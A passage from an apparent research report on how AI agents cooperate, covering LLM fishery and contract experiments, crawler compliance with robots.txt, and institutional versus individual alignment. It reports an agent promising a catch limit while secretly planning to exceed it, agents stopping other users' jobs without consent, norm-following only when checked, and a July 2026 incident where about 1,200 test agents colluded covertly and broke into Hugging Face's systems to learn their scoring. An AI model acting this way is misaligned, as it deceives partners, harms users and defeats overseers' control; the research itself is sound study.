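| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.17 |

Four of the five are at or near zero. GPT-5.4 Mini acted as if it preferred the other player to do worse, so a negative value would have fitted its choices better, but the method didn't allow one. GPT-4o chose so inconsistently that the data can't put an upper limit on its concern.

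These numbers don't predict what the same models do after an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, the four models with a λ near zero reached the best outcome in 0.5% of games without an agreement and in 88% of games with an unenforced one. An agent with a fixed λ near zero would have ignored an agreement that nobody enforced. The models either care more about partners they have made promises to, or keep promises for reasons that have little to do with the partner's payoff. A developer who measured λ only in games without communication would miss this change in behavior.

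### Contracts on the lake

The fishery experiment had 900 runs with groups of five agents. Huang and colleagues varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five, and told each agent to maximise either its own catch or the group's. In half the runs the fish doubled each month, and in the other half they multiplied by 1.5 or 2.5 at random. Agents could propose rules during the monthly discussion, and a proposal passed with three votes out of five.

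Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's total catch by about 120 tons, averaged over all conditions, and the fishery lasted about four months longer. For scale, the sustainable maximum is 600 tons when the fish always double. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced contracts didn't raise it, and lowered it by 28 tons when the fish always doubled.

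The enforced contracts failed mainly because they were too cautious. One GPT-4o group limited each agent to 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered to 75 tons, and any agent that exceeded the limit lost its catch for two months. When the fish always doubled, all-selfish groups with enforced contracts kept the fishery going for 8.3 months, compared with 6.2 without a contract, but they used only 65% of the sustainable catch instead of 84%. Agents also renegotiated clearly inefficient contracts in only 12% of rounds. Concern for others didn't prevent excessive caution, since some all-prosocial GPT-4o groups ended up catching about one ton per agent.

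Selfish agents tried to over-fish in 28% of rounds even when contracts were enforced, compared with 39% when they weren't. A smaller test suggests that the expectation of enforcement matters in itself. Grok agents with a fixed limit of 3 tons broke it in 51% of cases when the prompt said the limit would be enforced, and in 85% when the prompt said it wouldn't be.

The lake is a weaker test of the theorem than the short games are. In the theorem, concern helps because the agents know something that the contract leaves out. When the fish always double, "10 tons each" is a complete contract that any group could have written. The failures there show that these models write poor contracts, and better models or human lawyers might write better ones. When regrowth is random, the contract can't set a limit based on the coming month's rate, but the agents presumably don't know that rate either, because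 the fish multiply after the catch.

#### Voting for a rule that hurts the voter

Even a good rule can't help if the agents vote it down. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let eight models write laws, in the form of short programs, for a similar fishery. Each agent needed 7 tons a month to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving if they couldn't make laws, compared with 75% if they could, although this difference wasn't significant after a correction for multiple tests.

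When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, law-making barely helped. Agents often proposed removing a member so that the rest could survive, but the others nearly always voted against it. In a separate test with one fixed law, agents voted for it 8% of the time when a preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Agents also protected themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B supported 85% of its own proposals to remove another agent and 3% of its proposals to remove itself.

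Giving each group a 100-ton reserve raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents could pass laws that shared the reserve instead of removing anyone. A selfish majority can therefore adopt a useful rule if nobody loses much from it, but the vote on a rule that requires sacrifice depends on how much the agents care about one another.

### Would the result hold for hundreds of agents?

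Huang and colleagues conclude that prosocial agents are necessary for cooperation "at scale", but their games have two players, their fishery has five, and they never vary group size. Other GovSim studies usually have similarly small groups. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses groups of three and five. *Theory of Scene* goes up to 100 agents in a pasture, but without contracts.

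The experiments also tested only the two extremes of concern. Instructing agents to maximise the group's catch corresponds to λ = 1, far above the 0.375 that would deter a single agent from taking extra fish. The experiments therefore don't show how much concern a group of five needs, or whether a group of five hundred would need more.

A prompt is also easy for a user to change. Kumar and colleagues instead tried to build in dispositions by training copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described AI users as mostly helpful or mostly exploitative. Groups made up only of agents trained on the helpful version lasted 12 months in just 6 of 15 runs, worse than the untrained groups. The training may have damaged other abilities, since some agents still gave badly formatted answers after further training to correct this. Still, the result suggests that training a model towards prosocial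 beliefs won't necessarily make it manage a resource well.

#### One agent that doesn't care

When Kumar and colleagues put one agent trained on the exploitative version among four ordinary ones, none of the 15 groups reached month 12, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. In one run, the agent promised to keep to 10 tons and then privately planned to take 12, because the others might accept the difference as a mistake. Piatti and colleagues' GPT-4o groups were somewhat more resilient. When a greedy newcomer joined four established agents, the share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

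Contracts work best against agents like these. A program that capped every catch at 10 tons would have stopped the agent from taking 12, whatever it planned. Catches on the lake are visible, so the contract doesn't need the agent's cooperation. In the software project, a cap on slacking wouldn't work, because nobody could tell when an agent had exceeded it.

One bad agent could also ruin a group of fifty if it took enough fish. GovSim's rules would allow this, because any agent can ask for every fish in the lake, however large the lake is. In practice, the exploitative agents took about 23 tons each in the first month, 13 more than their share. In a lake ten times as large, with fifty agents, an extra 13 tons would lower the next month's stock by less than 3%. One agent that took this much would therefore not ruin the larger group, but the group would lose that protection if the number of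 bad agents grew with its size.

#### Do contracts become more incomplete as groups grow?

The theorem doesn't depend on the number of agents, so whether agents need more concern for others as the group grows depends on why their contract is incomplete. Limits on penalties needn't become a bigger problem in larger groups. An agent that takes an extra ton from the lake gains 0.6 tons in a group of five, and never more than 1 ton in a group of any size. A fine of one ton for each extra ton would therefore be enough for any number of agents.

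The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can be either busy or idle, five agents have 32 combinations and fifty have more than a thousand trillion. No contract could list them all, but many don't need to, because a rule like "at most 10 tons each" is as short for fifty agents as for five. The number of situations becomes a problem when the best action for one agent depends on the circumstances of many others, as it might when agents divide up scarce computing time. Even then, the theorem doesn't imply that the loss grows. The rarest situation becomes less likely as the number of situations increases, so the guaranteed minimum loss shrinks towards zero even if the actual loss increases.

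Hidden actions are the strongest reason to expect contracts to work less well in large groups. Suppose the agents could see how many fish were left but not how many each agent had caught. With two agents, each could work out the other's catch by subtraction. With fifty, each would know only the other 49's combined catch, so a contract couldn't single out the one that took too much. Someone would have to monitor every agent, or the contract would have to punish all of them if the total catch was too high.

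Built-in concern avoids this problem because an agent knows its own effort, but the other agents need to know that it has this concern. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before working together. If every agent checked every other, a group of five would need 20 checks and a group of five hundred would need 249,500. A trusted outside organisation could instead certify each agent once, but the group would then depend on that organisation to keep selfish agents out.

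## Web crawlers: voluntary restraint on the live internet

Websites have already tried most of these approaches on the programs that visit them. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually to build a search index or collect text for training AI models. A newer kind of program, the page fetcher, loads a page to answer a question someone has just asked a chatbot. Each request helps the company running the program, while the website pays for the server that answers it. If the server runs out of capacity, other visitors have to wait.

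Web crawling resembles the overfished lake, except that boats that overfish reduce their own catch, while a crawler's operator doesn't pay the site's hosting bill. Site owners bear much of the harm but aren't players in the same game, so even crawlers that cared fully about one another could ignore that harm unless they also cared about the sites.

Suppose a page is worth 0.02 cents to a crawler's operator, after the operator's own costs, and serving it costs the site 0.05 cents. To skip the page, the operator must weigh the site's costs at least 0.4 times as heavily as its own. This threshold is the same for one crawler or a thousand, as long as the server has spare capacity. Near the server's limit, each request also delays other visitors, so the harm is larger and a smaller weight would be enough.

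### A request in a text file

Since 1994, site owners have been able to publish a text file, robots.txt, that states which programs may fetch which pages. Owners can also use it to ask crawlers to wait between requests. The file later became a formal internet standard, but Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* that it isn't legally binding and that crawlers can ignore it.

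For decades, crawler operators and site owners had little reason for conflict, and the arrangement needed hardly any concern for others because both sides gained from it. Search crawlers made sites easier to find and sent them visitors, so owners who relied on advertising were glad to let them in, according to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for more than a fifth of web domains. An owner who wanted to keep a particular crawler out had to know its name, which was easier when there were few crawlers.

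AI companies fetch far more pages from websites than they send visitors back. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* reports that Google fetched 14 pages for every visitor it sent, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. Many site owners responded by tightening their robots.txt files. According to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), 12.7% of sites now ban AI crawlers by name, and another 27.2% ban all bots.

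### What the extra traffic did

The Wikimedia Foundation, which owns Wikipedia, has published some of the clearest figures on crawler traffic. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs.

Crawlers are also more expensive to serve than people. Readers tend to want the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of these in caching centres near the readers. Crawlers request everything, including the pages where Wikimedia Foundation engineers track bugs and review code, so more of their requests go to the main data centres. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of this expensive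 traffic. By these figures, a bot's page view was more than three times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

Smaller sites suffered more. SourceHut, which hosts open-source software, is one of many such projects struggling with aggressive crawlers, according to Techdirt. In January 2025, visits from OpenAI's crawlers took down the online shop of Triplegangers, which sells 3D models, according to *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*.

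Agents can cause the same kind of load. In October 2026, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of requests. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that these included hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, the free database of facts behind Wikipedia. Wikimedia says the agents may have contributed to an outage in May 2026, when half of outside queries to Wikidata timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

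### Which bots obey

Kim and colleagues tested robots.txt on a busy university website in early 2025. They published three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. The table shows how often five types of bot complied, with busier bots counting for more.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds between requests | Fetch only one part of the site | Stay off the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants (ChatGPT-User) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
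| AI data scrapers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers, such as Applebot | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Crawlers that analyse search rankings | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Browsers running without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Average compliance across the study's nine types of bot fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the full ban. An operator gives up more by obeying a ban than by slowing down, so we would expect this pattern if most operators care only a little about the sites. But the 62% figure overstates the delay's effect, because many bots were already waiting 30 seconds between requests when the delay was introduced.

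Compliance varied widely between operators. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot obeyed the full ban every time. Applebot obeyed it 4% of the time, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt. Some of the violations may have come from impostors, since any program can claim to be a well-known crawler. Others may have come from bots that hadn't seen the new rules. In the test of the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file.

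Later figures look worse. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter, the share was 30%, according to Digiday. TollBit helps publishers charge AI bots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The share would also rise even if no bot changed its behaviour, because sites were banning bots from more pages. But the number of AI visits was growing. TollBit counted one AI visitor in every 200 at the start of 2025, and one AI visit for every 31 human visits by the end of the year.

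### Rules that don't depend on goodwill

#### Making requests costly

One response is to make every visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before the site sends a page. The site doesn't need to know who the visitor is. If the puzzle takes a second, a person who reads thirty pages waits half a minute in total, while a crawler that fetches ten million pages needs about 116 days of processor time.

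At 4 cents an hour for a processor, solving the puzzles would cost the crawler's operator only about $110, or 0.001 cents a page. An operator that gains 0.02 cents from each page would readily pay that. A puzzle long enough to deter that operator would take 18 seconds, and few readers would wait that long. Short puzzles may still stop crawlers that aren't set up to solve them. Kim and colleagues also mention tarpits, which feed crawlers endless fake pages, and CAPTCHAs, which are meant to tell people from machines but which AI can now solve easily.

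#### Blocking by default

Site owners can also block crawlers. Cloudflare has let customers block all AI crawlers with one click since July 2024, as The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* notes. In July 2025, it began blocking training crawlers by default for new domains, which protected even owners who had never thought about crawlers.

The hardest case was Google, which uses one crawler for both search and AI training. Google sends about 88% of the visitors that sites receive through referrals, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), so few sites can block its crawler without risking most of those visitors. In July 2026, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced that from 15 September, customers who blocked training would also block the crawlers that Google, Apple and Microsoft use for both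 purposes.

Cloudflare dropped that plan. Rijo (2026) explains in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that those three crawlers can still fetch the pages, and Cloudflare adds a line to robots.txt asking their operators not to train on those pages. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, and the change turned those blocks into requests for the three companies. Microsoft doesn't plan to support the new request until early 2027. Owners can still block all three crawlers with a stricter setting, but their sites then disappear from search as well.

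After two years of building enforcement, Cloudflare again relies on promises from the operators that sites depend on most. Site owners can tell that Google fetched a page, but not whether Google trained a model on it. This is the hidden-action problem that made contracts fail in Huang and colleagues' software project.

#### Charging for pages

Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes a market that opened on 1 July 2025. A site sets a price, and its server quotes that price when a crawler requests a page. The crawler either agrees to pay or does not get the page. If the price equals the crawl's cost to the site, a selfish operator must take that full cost into account, as would an operator that puts a weight of 1 on the site.

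A year later, in *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value", since a company might fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers. Cloudflare is therefore testing payment per use with small AI search companies such as Ceramic.ai and You.com. That may be fairer to writers, but it controls load less well, because a company could fetch a page a thousand times and owe nothing if it never used the page in an answer.

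Most of the money so far has come from individual deals. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but think licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. Wikimedia charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows some scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026).

Proposed licensing standards would let a site state its terms in a form that programs can read. In September 2025, Cloudflare introduced signals that distinguish between search, use in AI answers, and training. Cloudflare (2025) reported that more than 3.8 million domains already used its service for declaring that they didn't want their content used for training. But a declaration has the same weakness as robots.txt. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as a preference signal being used as a licensing system,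 and proposes replacing it with a protocol for consent and payment.

#### Knowing who is asking

Blocking and charging both require a site to know who is running the crawler. A crawler normally identifies itself with a line of text that anyone can copy. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key.

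A signature shows which company sent the request but not necessarily which customer it was for, because one platform may run agents for thousands of customers. Lee and Becker propose that the platform add the customer's name to each request. A site could then admit one customer's agents and refuse another's, if it trusts the platform to report names honestly. Cloudflare gives "Verified" status to bots that identify themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. An operator that loses this status can lose access to a fifth of the web's domains, a much larger penalty than any single site could impose.

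#### Evasion and innocent casualties

An operator can avoid all this by disguising its bots as ordinary visitors. TollBit (2026) found that many companies selling scraping services don't follow robots.txt unless the customer asks them to. An AI company can buy pages from such a service instead of sending its own crawler.

Stricter rules also harm people who did nothing wrong. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic, including human readers, within six weeks, as PPC Land (2026) reports. Tori Noble argues on Techdirt that blocking automated programs hurts journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive, which preserves old copies of websites, though she accepts that AI bots can knock sites offline. Lee and Becker concede that their system of trust may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable".

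### More agents, or more to gain?

In Kim and colleagues' records, just two crawlers, Applebot and the Chinese search engine crawler YisouSpider, made 31% of all visits, counting those by people. Cloudflare's figures suggest that the purpose of crawling changed more than the number of companies doing it. Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025 and 52% in June 2026. A crawler's operator benefits from using a page for training even if the site gets no visitors in return.

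Traffic from agents acting for individual users is growing faster. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the security company HUMAN that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew about eightyfold in a year. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI traffic, so the number of agents can't explain most of the load so far, though it could become the main cause if this growth continues.

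Having fewer operators wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. A company that owned every boat on the lake would fish at the best level, but a company that ran every crawler would still have no reason to consider websites' hosting bills. It would try to keep useful sites online and might avoid fetching the same page twice.

Some of the load from crawlers benefits nobody. Conroy reports that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots re-fetches pages that haven't changed. The bots' operators would save money by skipping those pages, but they don't know which ones they are. Cloudflare is testing a signal that would identify them. As with drivers who misjudge which road will be empty, better information would help more here than greater concern for others.

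ClaudeBot stays off a site because Anthropic has decided that its bots follow robots.txt, not because the bot weighs the owner's interests against its user's. A default like this is voluntary for the company but works as an outside rule for every copy of its agents. It covers a million agents as easily as ten, so its success depends on how many operators adopt it and what they lose by doing so. Lee and Becker argue that Google's advantage from its combined crawler gives newcomers trying to catch up a reason to be evasive.

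One company can also reverse its default for all its agents at once. In Kim and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, obeyed the full ban every time. In December 2025, PPC Land reports, OpenAI removed the statement that this bot follows robots.txt from its documentation. OpenAI now says there that the rules may not apply, because a person asked for the page. Google and Perplexity say the same of their own page fetchers, while Anthropic says that all of its bots respect robots.txt. In the first half of 2026, TollBit found ChatGPT-User on forbidden pages at nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name. The two studies used different sites and methods, so they can't show exactly how much the bot's behaviour changed.

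## Aligning each agent or coordinating from outside: what each costs at scale

A selfish agent that has to pay for the harm it does behaves much like a considerate one. On Pigou's two roads, the best split puts half the drivers on the narrow road, where one more driver adds half an hour of delay in total. If the road's owner charges a toll worth half an hour, a selfish driver compares the narrow road's x hours plus the toll with the wide road's one hour, and drivers stop switching when x reaches 1/2. Drivers with λ = 1 would split the same way without a toll.

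A trip on the narrow road now takes 30 minutes, but drivers also pay a toll worth another 30 minutes to them, so everyone is as badly off as before. The whole saving goes into the toll revenue, and drivers gain only if the owner gives it back, for example in equal shares.

### Tolls and contracts in place of concern

The ten assistants that share a rate-limited service need a λ of 5/9 to stop sending duplicates. Reward exchange would give selfish assistants the same incentive if each kept a sixth of its reward and split the rest among the other nine. An assistant can't hand over five sixths of an answer, so the contract would need payments in a currency every user values equally. Willis and colleagues list such a currency as a requirement, along with rational agents and a way to make agreements binding.

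A fee on duplicate requests would move much less money than reward exchange, because nobody pays it if it works. Sending a second copy raises a user's chance of an answer by 23 percentage points, so a fee worth a quarter of an answer is enough to deter it. The same fee is still enough with a thousand assistants and capacity for five hundred requests, whereas reward exchange would leave each assistant with only 0.2% of its reward. But the operator has to count each assistant's requests to charge the fee, while reward exchange requires only a record of what each agent earned.

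A toll can also fail in the same way as concern for others. A toll that always equals the harm from current traffic would keep selfish drivers on the long routes where three drivers with λ = 1 can get stuck. In the best outcome, no two drivers share a stretch of road, so a toll fixed at the harm done in that outcome would be zero, and selfish drivers would leave the long routes.

Contracts can also settle who does what. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, three players do best when exactly two of them cooperate. If they share rewards equally, each of the three pairs is an equilibrium, but the players don't know which pair to form. An unequal contract can name the player who may defect and make each player's part worthwhile whatever the others do. But some players then keep only 3/11 (27%) of their reward, compared with 60% under equal sharing.

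### One model, many copies

If concern and outside rules can produce the same behaviour, the choice between them depends on what they cost and how often they fail. Concern has a large cost advantage because a developer can train a model once and run any number of copies. If making a model considerate costs $10 million, that is $10 per agent for a million agents and one cent for a billion. The total cost rises with the number of models and how often developers replace them.

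A million agents may run on only five models, which leaves five sets of preferences to train. Supporters of outside rules sometimes count each agent separately instead. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes shifting the work of alignment from the individual model to the system around it. A companion paper with the same main title (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that aligning N agents looks intractable if it means adjusting N separate sets of preferences.

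Test results are harder to reuse across many copies of a model, because the model's behaviour in a group of five may not predict its behaviour in a group of fifty. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran teams of 4 to 52 agents through 74 test scenarios. One pass with teams of Claude Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They warn that token use can rise quickly as more agents communicate.

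#### Staying considerate in use

A considerate model may also stop being considerate once somebody uses it. In *CoopEval*, the prompt told six models to maximise their own points in four one-off social dilemmas. The five newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. These results don't show how the models would behave without a selfish instruction, but any user can write one. Users may also abandon considerate agents if they copy whoever earns the most, and a developer whose agents give things away has a reason to make the next version less generous.

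In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that developers training an agent can reward or penalise only the behaviour they record, so an agent that always follows a norm gets the same scores as one that follows it only when it expects someone to check. They don't claim that training produces the second kind of agent, only that good scores can't rule it out. This would matter more as agents multiply, since a fixed number of reviewers would see a smaller share of what the agents do.

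Concern also requires an agent to know how its actions affect others. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent could see what all four tasks needed, and if the requests exceeded capacity, every allocation shrank in proportion. GPT-4.1 Mini agents reached 99.7% efficiency when prompted to maximise their own payoffs, but only 82.5% when prompted to maximise total welfare. Some of the welfare-maximising agents reasoned that caring about the whole system justified requesting more than their own tasks needed. With a congestion charge, the welfare-maximising agents reached 96.8%. Abdullah X noticed this pattern only after the main analysis and reports it for one model, so it needs a separate test.

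### The case for institutions

Pierucci and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on the agents' own values. Models may learn goals their developers didn't intend, they may treat safety instructions as optional when those get in the way, and agents that behave well alone may start to collude when they meet. The researchers therefore ask which surroundings would make compliance the agent's best choice, rather than which training makes a model comply.

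One proposal is a "governance graph", a public list of the positions an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. The graph also states what evidence moves an agent between positions and how it can return to good standing. A selfish agent and a considerate one whose concern has failed should both obey, because neither gains by breaking the rules.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that aligning individual models "will not suffice" once agents interact in lasting populations. He draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that managed shared resources through membership rules, monitoring and penalties. One of his proposals is a scientific journal for AI agents that do research. The agents' operators would earn credits when their agents review papers and spend them when their agents submit papers. The supply of reviews would then grow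 with submissions, however many agents there were. Törnberg accepts that agents might write superficial reviews to collect credits, so some reviews would need reviewing.

### What outside rules cost

#### Working out the rule

Willis and colleagues wrote a program that finds the contract under which agents keep as much of their own reward as possible. It checks every combination of choices, and the number of combinations doubles with each new player. In a game where all the players differed, solving time roughly tripled with each added player, from 0.02 seconds for 8 players to 86 seconds for 17. If it kept tripling, solving the game for 30 players would take more than four years.

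It applies only when the game has no pattern to exploit. When the players are alike, a short formula gives the answer for any number of them. Pooling all rewards and sharing them equally needs no calculation, but it leaves each agent with very little reward of its own.

Even a simple limit can lead some agents to request more than they need. In Abdullah X's computing test, one version limited every request to 30 units. Among welfare-maximising agents that needed less than 30, 2 of 256 requests were for exactly 30 when the agents couldn't see the limit, and 16 were when they could. None were after the prompt added that 30 was a ceiling and that agents should request only what they needed.

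#### Catching violations

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, deterrence requires that the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose an inspector can check ten agents a day. In a group of ten, the inspector catches every violation, and a fine equal to the gain is enough. In a group of a thousand, the inspector catches 1% of violations, so the fine has to be a hundred times the gain. Hiring more inspectors would keep the fine low, but the total cost of inspection would then grow with the group.

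Törnberg concedes that fines and bad reputations also work less well on agents that an operator can copy or replace, and he would hold the operators responsible instead. That could make enforcement cheaper, since there would be one company to fine rather than a million agents.

#### Paying for the administration

*The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) models a government that taxes agents and pays a bonus to those it believes cooperated. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with four random partners. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. The government sometimes pays defectors and misses cooperators by mistake. The table uses the paper's formulas, without administrative costs, to show what it would take to make cooperation as attractive as defection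 when everyone cooperates.

| Agents the government identifies correctly | Bonus needed | Tax rate needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 43% |
| 75% | 16 | 50% |
| 60% | 40 | 67% |

These transfers are large compared with the 12 a cooperator earns from its four games. They replace a λ of 2/3, because an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 and lowers its partner's payoff by 3.

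None of the figures in the table depends on how many agents there are. Vaccario and colleagues do make administrative costs proportional to the population, but tax revenue grows in the same proportion, so a larger population doesn't need a higher tax rate. They assume, rather than show, that the cost per agent stays constant. They find that administrative costs make perfect cooperation impossible, although a government that adjusts its accuracy well can still achieve high levels of cooperation.

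#### Getting everyone to agree

An agent may refuse to sign a voluntary contract if it expects others to behave well anyway. Willis and colleagues give the example of Chicken, a game in which a player earns 3 if both cooperate but 4 if it defects while the other cooperates. A player confident that the other will cooperate would earn less by signing a contract that makes it cooperate too.

If each agent independently had a 95% chance of signing, all of them would sign 90% of the time in a group of two, 60% of the time in a group of ten and less than 1% of the time in a group of a hundred. A platform that sets its terms in advance avoids this problem, since agents can only accept them or go elsewhere. The claim that the problem grows with the number of agents is also based on argument rather than measurement.

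### Four kinds of rule for self-interested models

*CoopEval* also added rules to its games that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. In some versions, the same players met repeatedly or could see a new partner's record. In others, players could let a mediator choose for them according to a plan everyone could read, or agree to contracts with payments that depended on what each player did. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

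The table gives average payoffs, where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the payoffs when simulated users gradually move to the models that earn more.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not tested |
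| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a rule, switching removed the more cooperative models, as it did in Willis and colleagues' large groups. With repeated play, a mediator or a contract, cooperation was advantageous, so switching favoured it. This is good evidence for coordinating agents from outside, since every model was instructed to look after its own interests.

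In theory, all the rules except the simpler kind of reputation could support full cooperation equally well, so the large differences in the middle column come from how well the models used the rules. More information about reputations made the results worse. In a game where one player had to trust another to share returns, most models wrote contracts that worked only half to two thirds of the time.

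All the games had two or three players, so the ranking may not hold for much larger groups. Repeated play, for instance, depends on meeting the same partners again, which becomes rare in a large population. But a mediator could in principle act for any number of agents.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

In the most centralised arrangement, a single agent acts for all the users. Paliskara and colleagues compared this with giving each user a separate agent. The separate agents received no shared goal, but most could message one another.

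In one task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a nightly budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed their changes tested and merged before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, so fitting one in meant moving someone else's routine appointment. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result.

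| Task | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

Without messages, the separate agents in the budget task managed only 7% and 2%.

Selfish boats on the lake fish too much, but many agents in the budget task did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop. Either way, agents that never act aren't taking resources for their users, and more concern for others wouldn't obviously make them act.

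Some models had the opposite fault. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Within the same scenario, runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than runs without it. An agent that cared only about the total might therefore interfere too, and the users whose jobs it stopped or shrank would have reason to object.

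Different fixes worked in different tasks. In the computing budget task, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead told to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. In the clinic task, they told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. This raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95% across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for a single agent without the new instructions. The clinic teams had 17 to 52 agents, so instructing each agent can work in a fairly large group if the instructions are specific.

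In a fourth task, agents arranged a shared meal or trip for their users, one of whom had a special request. The other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. The researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule. Letting only a team lead place the order barely helped.

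A single agent isn't always an option. Users from rival companies may not want to give one agent all their plans, and Paliskara and colleagues note that shared workspaces may not even have a team lead.

### Sellers who care about one another

Cooperation among competing sellers can make everyone else worse off, unlike in the cases so far, where more cooperation was better. In 1838 the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described a market in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. If production costs nothing and the price is 1 − X, where X is total output, each firm's profit has the same formula as a boat's catch on the lake.

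Here, however, customers benefit when the sellers "overfish". The table shows ten sellers that put different weights on one another's profits and none on their customers' benefit. The last three columns are shares of the largest combined benefit that sellers and customers could have.

| Weight on each other seller (λ) | Price, as a share of the highest anyone would pay | Sellers' profit | Customers' benefit | Total |
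|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 17% | 83% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 42% | 87% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

At λ = 1, each of the ten sellers cares about the others as much as itself, so together they act as a cartel and charge the monopoly price. If they gave customers the same weight as other sellers, a λ of 0.5 would lower the price to 5% instead of raising it to 35%.

Including customers' welfare in the total also reverses the effect of group size. On the lake, two selfish boats achieve 89% of the best total, but a hundred achieve only 4%. With customers included, two selfish sellers also achieve 89%, but ten achieve 99% and a hundred achieve 99.99%. The required weight therefore can't be calculated until someone decides whose welfare to include.

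The same warning applies to contracts. If ten rival sellers each kept a tenth of their profits and shared out the rest, this reward exchange would raise λ to 1 and lead them to charge the monopoly price. Willis et al. and *CoopEval* both mention collusion as a possible harm of their methods.

Agents can also cooperate at an outsider's expense without any market. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security test found an unauthorized way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, sharing discoveries and dividing the work. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the test would score them.

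### A written ban and an enforced one

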